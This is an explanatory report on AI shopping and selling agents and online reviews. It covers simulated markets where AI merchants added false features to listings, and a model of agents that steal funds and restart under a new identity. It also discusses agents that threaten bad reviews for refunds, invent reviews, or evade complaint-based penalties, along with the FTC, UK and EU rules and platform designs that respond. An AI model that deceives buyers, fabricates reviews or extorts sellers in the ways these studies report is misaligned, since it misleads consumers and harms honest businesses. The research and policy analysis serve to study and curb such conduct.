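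GPT-4o is also an old model, well behind those that run today's shopping agents. Sellers running on a newer model might be more honest, or they might work out that ratings didn't affect sales and cheat in every round. Buyers had instructions to rate honestly to help other buyers, and the simulation gave agents no way to trade ratings, such as a thumbs up for a refund. The experiment therefore tests how sellers treat an honest rating system and doesn't address how agents might corrupt one.

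The simulated platform also judged every challenge correctly, so a buyer who challenged an honest seller lost the $1 fee. Real platforms make mistakes, and if one wrongly upheld 20% of such challenges, a dishonest buyer would receive an average of $1.60 per challenge, or 60 cents after the fee. The honest seller would lose an average of $1.60 out of a $4 profit. False challenges would be profitable whenever the error rate was above 12.5%, and an agent could file one after every purchase. Warrants are therefore better suited to claims that a platform can check cheaply, such as a battery's capacity, than to claims like "comfortable".

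*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with 250 human buyers and AI sellers over about 5,000 rounds of sales. The AI sellers deceived people too, and making them stake money on their claims limited the deception. Lei and colleagues add that these warrants raised honest sellers' profits. Warrants therefore seem to help even when the buyers are human. The two teams share a researcher and use the same design, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

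### When a good record is worth destroying

In TruthMarketTwin, a seller can escape a bad record by resetting its identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when a seller with a good reputation should keep it and when the seller should exploit it once, then start again.

A reputation in this model consists of a score and the amount of history supporting it, which together determine how much business customers entrust to the agent. An honest agent earns a monthly fee on that business, while a dishonest one can steal a share of it once, pay to set up a new identity and return with almost no reputation.

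Suppose a travel-booking agent handles $10,000 of customers' money a month and keeps 6%, or $600, in fees. It could instead steal 70% of one month's money, or $7,000, and then spend $500 on a new account that attracts only 1% as much business. These proportions come from the paper's numerical example. If the agent's operator values a dollar next month at 90 cents today, honest work forever is worth 600/(1 − 0.9) = $6,000. Stealing is worth more, because the $7,000 minus $500 for the new account, plus about $54 in discounted fees from it, comes to $6,554.

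The table shows what changes this result. It uses the paper's simplest case, in which reputations change so slowly that the new account stays small.

| Situation | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a month | $6,000 | $6,554 |
| Only $1,000 a month | $600 | $254 |
| $10,000 a month, but next month's dollar is worth 95 cents | $12,000 | $6,614 |
| $10,000 a month, with a $2,000 stake | $5,600 | $4,550 |

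The first two rows show that a better reputation can make a seller less safe, contrary to the usual assumption. The seller has more to lose by cheating, but it also handles more money that it could steal. In this example, the agent stays honest until it handles about $4,460 a month. Above that it gains by cheating, so customers would see its best record just before it took their money and disappeared.

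Leaving aside the cost of starting again, a better reputation makes an agent more tempted to cheat when θ is greater than *f*/(1 − δ), where θ is the share it can steal, *f* is the fee and δ is the value today of next month's dollar. In the first row, 0.7 is greater than 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, so temptation grows with reputation. If next month's dollar is worth 95 cents today instead of 90, the right-hand side doubles to 1.2, and a better reputation makes the agent more careful. A good reputation is therefore more likely to tempt an impatient operator, and an operator may be impatient simply because it expects the platform to shut it down soon.

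The seller of a $15 kettle usually has much less to steal. If the marketplace holds the payment until the parcel arrives, or refunds buyers from the seller's balance, the share a cheat can keep may be close to zero. The model applies best to agents that hold customers' money and can't be traced. Gatta and colleagues have in mind agents that trade on blockchains, public ledgers where anyone can open an account without showing identification. A proposed standard called ERC-8004 gives such agents a public identity and a place to collect ratings, but doesn't tie the identity to a verified person or company. Amazon can ask a seller for business documents and bank details, and use them to recognize a cheat who returns.

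### What a stake changes

The last row of the table adds a stake, money that the agent deposits in proportion to the business it handles and loses if it steals. A $2,000 deposit lowers the gain from stealing by $2,000. It also costs the operator $40 of the $600 fee, at 2% a month, because the money can't be used elsewhere. Honest work is now worth about $1,050 more than stealing, and in this example the stake makes it more profitable than stealing at every level of business.

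A larger stake could encourage the theft it is meant to prevent if it makes honest work unprofitable. That would happen if locking up $2,000 cost the operator more than $600 a month. Gatta and colleagues exclude stakes this expensive and leave them for later work. Within those limits, they show in the simplest case that raising the stake never makes cheating worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise have stayed honest.

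In the model, starting again is also a real punishment when reputations take a long time to build. A cheat who can keep the old account, with a lower score but years of history, has more reason to steal than one who has to start from nothing. When the researchers solved the full model numerically, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations if the agent had to restart.

Fake reviews undermine this punishment. Suppose $2,400 of fake reviews gave the booking agent's new account all its old business back within a month. The agent could then steal $7,000 every month and keep $4,600 after paying for the reviews, compared with $600 for honest work. Cheap fake reviews would therefore not only mislead buyers about individual products but also make it more attractive for agents to start over under a new identity.

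The model is not based on data, and its customers never learn. They keep entrusting more money to agents with better reputations, even when those agents are the most likely to steal. Real customers would probably learn from a few large thefts and limit how much they entrusted to any untraceable agent. This would protect them but also reduce honest agents' business.

### Penalizing liars without knowing the truth

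The platforms in TruthMarketTwin can tell whether a warranted claim is true. Most real platforms can't check every claim, but they do receive complaints. Yang and colleagues tested whether complaints alone are enough to deter AI merchants from lying in their listings. They built simulated markets from the real catalogs of 3,350 brands, with almost 794,000 products. Each merchant saw some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote a listing. The researchers counted an added feature as false if the full catalog entry didn't support it. This may slightly overstate how often merchants lied, because catalogs can leave out true features.

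Telling merchants to be honest did little good. When they were competing for sales, 63% to 80% of the features they added were still false. The researchers tried six wordings, including a polite request, a strict order and an ethical appeal. Only a warning about damage to the merchant's reputation made much difference, and only for two of the four models. When merchants were under pressure to win at all costs, the warning lowered the false share to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the share stayed at 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

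The researchers then designed a penalty that lowers a merchant's rating when too many buyers complain. Honest sellers get some complaints by mistake, so the rule ignores a normal amount. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain, the rule might count only complaints beyond 7.5% of buyers. It would then not penalize an honest seller with a 5% complaint rate, but would penalize a dishonest seller at 20% for the 12.5 percentage points above the threshold.

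The rule also penalizes merchants with high ratings more heavily. The researchers assume that buyers trust these merchants more and are less likely to complain when misled, so each complaint should count for more. With their settings, the penalty for an excess complaint is 4.6 times as large for a five-star merchant as for one with no stars. They based this figure on their assumption about trust, not on data from real complaints.

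Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint and 96% under each of three established methods for updating reputations. The new rule also gave the best overall results for all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales.

### The penalty alone didn't make merchants honest

Falling ratings protected buyers by steering them away from merchants that lied. But losing sales barely changed how much those merchants lied. They lied less only when the researchers also sent them a short note each time their rating fell, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what they had recently changed. The note didn't mention honesty. A similar note that didn't mention reputation or sales had almost no effect.

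With the note and a lasting memory of the lesson, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 to 34 points for the other two. Without the memory, merchants went back to lying each time their ratings recovered.

But the merchant, not the platform, normally writes its agent's instructions, and a seller who profits from false claims has no reason to add such a note. Platforms could send one with every fall in ratings, but a seller could tell its agent to ignore it. The loss of sales is therefore the more dependable part of the system, because it works even if the agent never changes.

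A liar could also try to stay just below the complaint limit. The researchers calculated that a perfectly rational liar could mislead only 2.3% of buyers this way, or 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. When they told real models to exploit the limit, the models lied so much that complaints exceeded it and they lost their ratings, though they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers across the rounds tested.

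All of this assumes that nobody can buy complaints or silence. The simulation generated complaints with a formula, so merchants couldn't offer refunds for silence and buyers couldn't threaten to complain. If the lying seller with a 20% complaint rate persuaded 63 of every 100 unhappy buyers to keep quiet, its rate would fall to 7.4%, just under the limit, and it would avoid any penalty. A rival could also push an honest seller with a 5% complaint rate over the limit with fewer than 30 false complaints per 1,000 customers. Shopping agents that bargained over complaints could therefore defeat the rule in either way, even if the merchant's own agent didn't write a more convincing listing.

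## Which of these practices does the law forbid?

In the United States, a seller who pays a customer to post a five-star rating breaks a federal rule. Paying a customer to raise an existing one-star rating to five probably doesn't break the rule, although an older and weaker law may apply. The rule doesn't apply to the customer in either case. Regulators designed it to stop dishonest businesses, so it is fairly clear about sellers and their agents but leaves many questions about buyers' agents unanswered.

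### What the American rule covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 21, 2024, bans several specific practices.

| Section | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 465.2 | Writing, creating, selling or buying reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described | A kettle seller invents a happy customer |
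| 465.4 | Giving anything of value for a review that has to be positive, or has to be negative | $5 off the next order for five stars |
| 465.5 | Certain reviews by managers, employees and their relatives that hide the connection | The owner praises the kettle under a private name |
| 465.6 | Presenting a site the company controls as an independent reviewer | The kettle's maker runs a "best kettles" site |
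| 465.7 | Using groundless legal threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations to stop a review; hiding negative reviews while claiming to show most or all of them | The seller threatens a baseless lawsuit over a one-star review |
| 465.8 | Selling or buying fake followers, views and similar figures | The seller buys 10,000 followers |

Section 465.3 of the FTC's rule is empty because the agency dropped a proposed ban on reusing reviews of one product to sell a different one. The rule counts a star rating without text as a review, so it covers the ratings that would be easiest for agents to trade.

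A business that writes, creates or sells a false review can be liable under Section 465.2 even if it had no reason to think the review was false. A business that buys one is liable only if it knew or should have known that the review was false. The FTC staff's answers to common questions list some warning signs, such as reviews that appear too soon after purchase or describe the wrong product. These answers aren't binding, but they are the best guide to how the agency reads its rule.

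The FTC Act already banned deceptive reviews, so the rule mainly changes the financial consequences. In 2021 the Supreme Court barred the FTC from using the method it had often used to get refunds for consumers. In its notice of the final rule, the FTC (2024) explained that it can now get refunds for violations of the rule in one proceeding instead of two, and can also seek civil penalties. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), and courts can impose penalties only for knowing violations. If each fake review counted as one violation, the 50 fake reviews that cost $1,200 in the earlier example could bring penalties of up to $2.65 million.

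A store that merely displays its customers' reviews isn't liable under Section 465.2 when some of them are fake, and FTC staff say the rule doesn't require it to investigate them. But a platform can still break the FTC Act by misleading people about where its ratings come from. The FTC accused the review site Sitejabber of counting ratings from shoppers who hadn't yet received their orders. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews* reports that, without those ratings, one business would have averaged 2.19 stars. A marketplace that let agents rate products at checkout, then displayed those ratings as customers' experiences, could face the same accusation.

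None of the rule's sections on reviews mentions AI. When the FTC proposed the rule in 2023, its evidence that fake reviews are common included reports that generative AI makes them easier to write. But a review breaks the rule because it misrepresents something, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A customer can use a chatbot to tidy up an honest review, but a seller can't use one to write reviews from customers who don't exist. FTC staff similarly say the rule allows AI avatars in advertising unless the testimonials they deliver are fake or false.

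### Experience, opinion and a bare five stars

FTC staff say ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they write in a review or leave out, though people in the business of selling or creating fake reviews can be. So a shopper who accepts one free kettle in exchange for a five-star review isn't liable under the rule, but the seller is.

The staff answers also distinguish a reviewer's experience, meaning what happened when they used the product, from their opinion of it. Section 465.2 covers only misstated experience, so it applies to a reviewer who writes "The lid has never leaked" when the lid leaks every morning, but not to one who writes "I like this kettle" when they hate it.

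A five-star rating with no text may or may not count as a false review. The FTC's warning letter describes a reviewer's experience as "whether the experience was positive or negative", which suggests that five stars from someone with a cracked kettle would be false. Under the staff's narrower definition, the same rating might be only an insincere opinion. The difference matters mainly when an agent picks the stars itself and nobody pays for them, because Section 465.4 forbids a seller from paying for the rating in either case.

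### A seller's agent buys five stars

If a seller tells its agent to raise a kettle's rating and the agent offers customers $5 off for a five-star review, the seller has broken Section 465.4, even if it didn't know about the offer. This is the clearest violation among the likely cases involving agents. Disclosing the discount in each review wouldn't make the offer legal.

A seller's agent that learns to hint at the rating it wants, rather than state it, also breaks the rule. FTC staff give the example of a steakhouse that offers a $5 coupon to customers who tell it how much they "loved" their visit, which implies that only praise will earn the coupon. The agent could legally offer the $5 for any honest review, favorable or not, but failing to disclose the payment could still violate the FTC Act.

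The seller also appears to be liable if the buyer's agent suggests the deal, since Section 465.4 covers any payment made in exchange for a positive review. The rule doesn't make the buyer liable, so a shopping agent could propose a rating trade in every dispute, and it would be up to each seller's agent to refuse. The shopping agent's provider is at greater legal risk, especially if it takes a share of the proceeds. FTC staff say brokers of fake reviews are generally liable, and a company that sold its users' five-star ratings would closely resemble a broker.

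The seller could argue that nobody told the agent to pay for praise, but probably without much success. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the law determines how a federal court would apply the FTC's rule, but both weigh against the seller's argument.

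The penalty is less certain because it depends on what the seller knew. A court can infer knowledge from the circumstances, so a seller whose discounts all went to people who had just posted five-star reviews would struggle to claim it didn't know. If a seller's agent made three such offers among thousands of ordinary messages, the seller might avoid a penalty, even if it had to stop the offers.

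### A seller's agent pays to change or remove a review

FTC staff say the rule doesn't prohibit paying a customer to change or remove a review. Section 465.4 covers payment for the "writing or creation" of reviews, and Section 465.7 covers threats, so neither applies to these payments. Presumably neither applies to paying a customer never to post a complaint.

A seller's agent that offers $5 for a new five-star rating therefore exposes the seller to civil penalties. The seller apparently isn't exposed if the agent instead waits for a one-star rating and pays the customer $5 to raise it to five. A court might disagree and treat the revised rating as a new review. Unless one does, an agent designed to avoid legal risk has a reason to target unhappy customers, whose ratings later buyers most need to see.

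The FTC Act may still apply. FTC staff warn that paying customers to change or remove truthful negative reviews can distort what people think of a business, and so may be unfair or deceptive. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

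Later buyers can't avoid being misled by a missing review, because they don't know it is missing. The seller's best argument is that the unhappy customer got a refund, but it could have given the refund without placing a condition on the review, so the condition mostly benefits the seller. Injury would be harder to prove, because one missing complaint about a $15 kettle costs each later buyer very little. But the FTC can count small harms to many people as a substantial injury, and an agent that made the same offer to every critic would leave a written record of every offer.

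Another federal law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, voids standard contract terms that restrict customers' reviews. Congress was mainly concerned with fine print that customers accept when they buy. A seller's agent might be imposing such a term if it sent every critic the same take-it-or-leave-it settlement requiring them to delete their reviews, but it is unclear whether the Act covers settlements made after the sale.

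FTC staff say a business may contact a critic to resolve the complaint and may ask a satisfied customer to update the review. The seller's agent could therefore send a working kettle first, then ask for an update without making anything depend on the answer. But if it threatened a lawsuit with no basis in law or evidence, it would break Section 465.7. That section applies to "anyone", so a court could conceivably apply it to the agent's provider as well as the seller.

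### A buyer's agent threatens a bad review

Section 465.7 protects reviewers from pressure to stay silent, but nothing in the rule protects sellers from a buyer's agent that threatens to post a review. The seller has to rely on the platform or on extortion law, which in the United States varies by state.

Extortion law is hard to apply to a threat to post an honest bad review unless the seller gives a refund, because posting the review and asking for the refund are both legal. In a 2014 case, small businesses accused Yelp of manipulating their reviews to make them buy advertising. The Ninth Circuit held that threatening economic harm to get money isn't extortion unless the target had a right to be free of that harm or the person making the threat had no right to seek the payment.

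By this standard, a buyer with a cracked kettle who demands the $15 back and threatens an honest one-star review is probably just bargaining hard. One who demands $130 and threatens to falsely report a fire is much closer to extortion, because the seller has a right not to be harmed by lies. If the kettle really is cracked but the buyer demands $130, the case falls in between, and courts would have to decide whether the extra $115 was an inflated claim for compensation or a payment for silence.

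Under English law, the Theft Act 1968 makes a demand backed by a threat blackmail unless the person making it believes both that they have reasonable grounds for the demand and that the threat is a proper way to enforce it.

AI agents complicate this because extortion normally requires intent. The user may have typed only "get my money back", and the agent's provider may never have seen the message. A prosecutor might then find no person who intended to make the threat, even though the seller received the same message a human blackmailer might send. The case against the user is stronger if they approved the message, or kept using the agent after learning how it got refunds. The case against the provider is also stronger if it knew its agent often made such threats and left it running.

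Civil claims depend less on intent than criminal charges do. If an agent falsely posts that a kettle caught fire, the seller may have a claim for defamation. A court would have to decide whether the user, the agent's provider or both had published the statement.

### The Rytr order and its withdrawal

The FTC has changed its mind about whether a company is responsible for reviews that its AI writes for customers. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, of breaking the FTC Act by offering a tool that generated reviews. The complaint alleged that the tool added specific details that users had never supplied. According to the FTC's summary, some subscribers used it to produce hundreds of reviews and others tens of thousands. Rytr agreed to an order that banned it from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews. The Commission approved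 the order that December, with two members dissenting.

The Commission alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people. It also alleged that the service was unfair in itself, because it could produce false reviews in bulk and had little or no legitimate use.

A year later, under a new majority, the Commission withdrew the order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejects both theories. It lists three situations in which a supplier can be responsible for a customer's deception:

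- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive.

The new majority found that none of them matched the complaint. Rytr's tool could produce an honest first draft for a customer to edit, and the complaint didn't identify any published false review. The unfairness theory also failed, because the complaint hadn't shown that consumers had suffered or were likely to suffer harm. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and later became the FTC's chairman, argued that the original theory would also condemn makers of pencils and typewriters. The withdrawal had a political purpose as well. One reason the FTC gave in its announcement was a White House instruction to review past orders that might burden AI innovation.

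The new majority is right that the ban would have blocked honest uses, such as polishing a customer's own words. But its reasoning is less convincing for the heaviest users. Nobody buys and tries tens of thousands of products, so a company that sees an account generate that many reviews has good reason to suspect fraud. The withdrawal was based on what the complaint failed to allege, so a future case could turn out differently if there is evidence that fake reviews were published and that the company knew about the fraud.

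### An agent's provider posts invented reviews

The reasoning that helped Rytr would be much less help to a company whose shopping agent automatically reviews every purchase, like the one that called its user's new shoes comfortable without asking. Rytr gave its customers drafts, and the complaint didn't show that any had reached the public. The shopping company's own agent writes and posts the reviews, so the company's records would show what the agent published and whether it had asked the user.

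The wording of Section 465.2 seems to cover this case. It applies to a business that writes or creates a review misrepresenting the reviewer's experience, even if the business doesn't sell the product or have any connection with its seller. If the shoes are still in the box, the review also falsely implies that the user has worn them. The company could argue that "comfortable" is only an opinion, but this defense is weak when nobody held that opinion.

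Its better defense is that the user is the author and the agent is a tool. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about Perplexity's assistant accessing Amazon. If a court accepted this argument for reviews, the author would be an ordinary consumer, whom the rule doesn't cover. The shoe seller wouldn't be liable because it didn't buy the review, and the hosting exemption would protect the store. No one would then be liable under the rule for a false review published without anyone reading it first.

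Courts could avoid that strange result by looking at who chose the content. A user who tells the agent to say the shoes are comfortable has written the review in any ordinary sense, unlike a user who never turned off a default setting. No court appears to have ruled on either situation. Even if the company were liable, it could contest the penalties by arguing it didn't know its agent was inventing experiences, but that argument would fail once its own tests or users' complaints had revealed the problem.

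### Which cases have used the rule?

The FTC first invoked the rule in early 2025 against Growth Cave, which sold business courses and a credit repair service. The FTC alleged that Growth Cave had taken about $50 million from customers with false promises of income, and that the people praising one program in its video advertisements were Growth Cave employees. The FTC's *GrowthCave Complaint* lists the review rule among the laws the company allegedly broke. State AG Report's *FTC Settlement Targets Deceptive Business Opportunity and Credit Repair Scheme*, which describes the later settlement, names three other laws but not the review rule, so reviews were probably a minor part of the case.

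On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it didn't name. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls the letters the first public enforcement action under the rule, although the Growth Cave complaint came earlier. The published template for the letters gives the example of a company that pays employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. The letters gave each company five business days to describe what it would change, but they weren't formal findings.

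The FTC withdrew the Rytr order on the same day it issued the warning letters about consumer reviews. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) treats the two decisions together as a guide to the agency's priorities. The decisions are consistent if the FTC wants to pursue businesses that use fake reviews and leave general-purpose writing tools alone. A shopping agent that posts reviews by itself doesn't clearly belong to either group.

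The case most relevant to AI concerns TruHeight, a Nevada company that sold supplements supposed to make children taller. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges two violations of the rule. Employees wrote reviews while posing as customers, including one about a daughter who had grown three inches in four months. The company also offered customers 10% off their next order for a five-star review with a photo.

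TruHeight had used AI too. In 2023 it paid a contractor to run about 176 fake Facebook and Instagram profiles, which posted comments written by ChatGPT, some of them describing experiences with the supplements. One of the owners told the contractor to vary the internet addresses so that Facebook wouldn't notice, but Facebook still detected the activity and suspended almost 50 of the profiles in one week.

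The FTC challenged these comments under the FTC Act because the rule didn't exist in 2023. The rule might not have covered them anyway, since it counts something as a consumer review only if it is published on a site at least partly dedicated to reviews. Invented praise that an agent posts in ordinary social media comments could also fall outside that definition, although it might still count as a testimonial if it served as advertising.

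The FTC's final order imposed a $4 million judgment on TruHeight and its owners but required them to pay only $750,000, because they couldn't afford the rest. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026) described the settlement as all the compensation for consumers that they could pay.

In May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as local repair firms while employing no technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the complaint invokes the Consumer Reviews Rule and seeks civil penalties. The company's owner, employees and relatives allegedly wrote five-star reviews, some with photos of real people taken without permission, and bought others.

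Two cases from the fall of 2026 also involve reviews, but the rule's role in them is less clear. In October a federal court halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation. The FTC accuses the company of deceptive review practices and of defrauding people who wanted help with sextortion, blackmail that uses sexual images.

In November SHEIN, the fast-fashion retailer, agreed to pay $100 million to settle a case mostly about late deliveries, poor customer service and unsupported claims about its suppliers. In *Did you order from Shein?*, Richards (2026) reports that SHEIN allegedly approved four- and five-star reviews automatically if they contained certain helpful words, but held lower-rated reviews with the same words for extra screening. It also allegedly suppressed reviews from customers who had returned items. Richards mentions a federal rule on shipping times but not the review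 rule. In *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, D'Innocenzio (2026) quotes the company as saying that it does not admit liability and disagrees with parts of the FTC's account.

A seller that screens low ratings more strictly than high ones, and presents the result as what customers think, is doing something close to what Section 465.7 forbids. Leaving out customers who returned their purchases is harder to classify, because a return isn't a rating and some people return shoes they like because the size is wrong. But excluding these customers removes many of the people most likely to complain. A seller's agent told to treat positive and negative reviews equally could find a neutral-sounding filter like this one, which the FTC would have to challenge mainly under the FTC Act.

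These cases probably deter established companies more than the sellers who buy most fake reviews on Amazon. A one-in-2,200 chance of the maximum penalty would double the expected cost of a $24 fake review. But the FTC has brought only a few cases, and it can't easily collect a penalty from a seller in China whose broker lives in Bangladesh.

### Stricter duties in Britain and the EU

The United Kingdom requires platforms to do more. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025, a business that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. A British store therefore can't wait for someone to complain about a fake review, as an American store safely can. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the Act, can decide for itself that a company has broken the law and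 fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The British definition of a fake review is also simpler, covering any review that claims to be based on a person's genuine experience but isn't. The shoe review would qualify whether "comfortable" was an experience or an opinion. An agent's statement that a parcel arrived two days late would be allowed if readers could see that it came from delivery records. The Act also bans reviews that conceal a payment, even one that didn't depend on praise, and the sale of services that help businesses break these rules.

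In the EU, a business that shows reviews has to tell shoppers whether and how it checks that they come from real customers. It can't claim that the reviews are from real customers without taking reasonable steps to make sure. Italy has fined Trustpilot over "verified" labels. EU law also bans posting false reviews, or commissioning someone else to post them, to promote products. A seller's agent that posts fake praise clearly falls under this ban. A shopping agent that invents a review because it is set to review every purchase may not be promoting anything, so it is less clear that the ban applies.

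British and EU consumer laws also mainly regulate businesses. A buyer whose agent threatens a bad review isn't acting as a business, so sellers there would usually have to turn to criminal law or the platform, as in the United States.

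## Which review rules would keep ratings informative?

The law puts few limits on buyers' agents, so platforms' rules will largely determine how agents affect ratings. Good rules could improve ratings as well as prevent damage, because an agent could be a better reviewer than most people.

### Reviewers that never forget

A shopping agent could report on every purchase, including the routine ones that people seldom review. It could also record checkable facts, such as whether the model number matched the listing and how long a refund took. A year after someone buys a kettle, the agent could ask them whether it still works, which they couldn't have known if they reviewed it in the first week.

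eBay has already automated part of this job. Since the end of April 2025, it has entered positive feedback for British sellers when a tracked order arrives on time and the buyer neither leaves feedback nor reports a problem within seven days. eBay's *Updates to Feedback* explains that these entries count toward the seller's score and that a buyer's own feedback replaces them. eBay's *Get recognised for great service* announces the same feature for Australia.

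An automatic entry for a kettle is accurate about the delivery but gives later buyers no information about the kettle itself. It also replaces the silence of buyers who were unhappy but didn't want to say so, and that silence is a useful clue.

### What silence reveals

Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis showed in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015) that buyers' silence is a useful clue to a seller's quality. The percentage of positive ratings that eBay displays ignores buyers who leave no rating. Nosko and Tadelis's measure, "effective percent positive", divides positive ratings by all of a seller's transactions, so each silent buyer lowers it.

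In this invented example, two sellers look identical until the ratings include silent buyers. The last row assumes that 90% of silent buyers' orders qualify for eBay's automatic feedback.

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive ratings | 792 | 495 |
| Negative ratings | 8 | 5 |
| No rating | 200 | 500 |
| Displayed percentage | 99% | 99% |
| Effective percent positive | 79.2% | 49.5% |
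| Displayed percentage with automatic feedback | 99.2% | 99.5% |

Nosko and Tadelis then tested the measure in a field experiment on eBay. For a random group of buyers, the site's search results favored sellers with a higher effective percent positive. Those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again, which suggests they had better experiences.

eBay didn't display the measure, so sellers had little reason to manipulate it. If it became public, a seller could raise it by paying for feedback, since rebates like those in Cabral and Li's experiment draw out silent buyers. Silence also varies for innocent reasons, since collectors may enjoy discussing a rare stamp more than a phone cable. A platform should therefore compare sellers of similar goods.

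Automatic ratings can destroy the signal altogether. In the table's last row, seller B overtakes seller A because eBay counts buyers who leave no feedback as satisfied, and B has more of them. eBay can still recover the original figures because it knows which ratings it added. A platform couldn't do this if shopping agents posted five stars by default under their users' names.

If an agent asked its user for an opinion and posted the answer, that would be more informative than no review. If the user didn't reply, the agent could report the delivery and record "no opinion". Platforms could then keep counting the buyers who give no opinion, although that count would increasingly reflect how people respond to their agents' questions.

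The option to criticize matters too. Keser and Späth (2020), in *The Value of Bad Ratings*, had people play 20 rounds of an investment game. An investor could send up to 10 units to a recipient, the experimenter tripled the amount, and the recipient chose how much to return. The investor then rated the recipient for future partners to see. Investors trusted recipients significantly less when they could leave only a positive rating or none than when they could also leave a negative one. When they could leave only a negative rating or none, they trusted recipients about as much as when they could leave either kind.

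The game had no refunds or bribes, but it suggests that a market would lose its negative ratings, which are the more valuable ones, if agents gave praise automatically and took money to withhold their users' complaints.

### Separating the refund from the rating

A platform can weaken rating trades by deciding refunds on evidence, such as a photo of a cracked kettle, regardless of what the buyer writes in the review. The seller then can't use a $15 refund to buy silence, because the buyer will get it anyway. eBay moved in this direction in April 2025, when it stopped automatically removing feedback in Britain if the seller had offered free returns, taken the item back and refunded the buyer. Later buyers may want to know about both the bad experience and the refund.

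The seller could still offer $20 for silence, but a payment above the refund is easier to recognize as a bribe because the extra $5 isn't needed to refund the broken kettle. The greater danger is that a platform approves refunds too readily and invites false claims, as some Chinese platforms seem to have done.

Locking the rating before any refund talks would go further. When a buyer opened a complaint, the platform would ask for a product rating and lock it, so the buyer and seller could no longer trade a better rating for a refund. The platform could also hide the rating until the talks ended, but the lock alone would prevent the trade.

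But the seller would also gain nothing by sending a new kettle. In the laboratory experiment by Bolton and colleagues, most sellers with a negative rating improved the quality when buyers could withdraw the rating. A platform could preserve some of that incentive with a separate score for how the seller handled the complaint. If a bad score there cost the seller $20 in future profit, replacing a $15 kettle would still be worthwhile. A blackmailer could threaten the seller with a loss of only $20, compared with the $130 ransom in the earlier example.

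This rule would fail if agents could bargain before the lock. An agent might message the seller, "Can we settle this before I rate the kettle?" So the platform would have to collect the rating before letting buyers discuss a problem, which would irritate people with a simple question. Some early ratings would also be wrong, perhaps because the buyer hadn't found the kettle's power switch. The buyer could add a correction, but letting them change the stars would allow bargaining over ratings again. A blackmailer with several accounts could still threaten to buy again and post more reviews.

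### Showing what happened to a review

A less drastic rule would let buyers change their ratings but mark any change that followed a payment. In the earlier example, a seller with 900 positive ratings out of 1,000 reached 95% by giving 50 unhappy buyers a discount for changing theirs. If the platform noted that 50 buyers had switched to positive after receiving a discount, readers could work out the original 90%. The platform could also keep a count of reviews deleted after a refund.

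The mark should specify what the buyer received, because replacing a faulty product is very different from paying $5 for praise. Few people would read these marks on every page, but their shopping agents could. However, platforms can see only payments made through their own systems. A seller can avoid the mark by sending the $5 through PayPal, or by paying before the buyer posts anything, so that the review never changes.

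Labeling agent-written reviews would address a different problem, agents that invent experiences. eBay already labels its automatic feedback. According to a seller quoted in Value Added Resource's *eBay Introduces Automatic Positive Feedback For Sellers*, "eBay automated feedback" appears where the buyer's username would normally be. Readers who look at individual entries can tell automatic feedback from buyers' own, but the headline percentage combines the two.

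A better system would also keep separate averages. Delivery reports from agents could count toward a delivery score, while only people's opinions would affect the star rating. If a buyer used AI to tidy up their own words, the opinion would still be theirs, so the label should distinguish such a review from one that the agent made up.

Text detectors can't make that distinction, so the platform would have to rely on agents' developers to label reviews honestly. It could give agents their own posting channel that adds the label automatically, and block developers that avoid it. This would probably stop a reputable company's agent from carelessly making up a claim that shoes are comfortable, but a fraudster would avoid the label by using the ordinary review form.

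### One person, one purchase, one review

Ratings can be cheap to manipulate when reviewers don't have to prove who they are or what they bought. One example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for identifying and rating agents on blockchains. Its registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains and found that the median cost of manipulating a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

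The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on each of the three blockchains as coordinated fakes. Removing those reviewers' feedback would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum with no valid ratings, compared with 78% and 87% of rated agents on the other two. Faking a rating can also take very little effort. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top rating lifts the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

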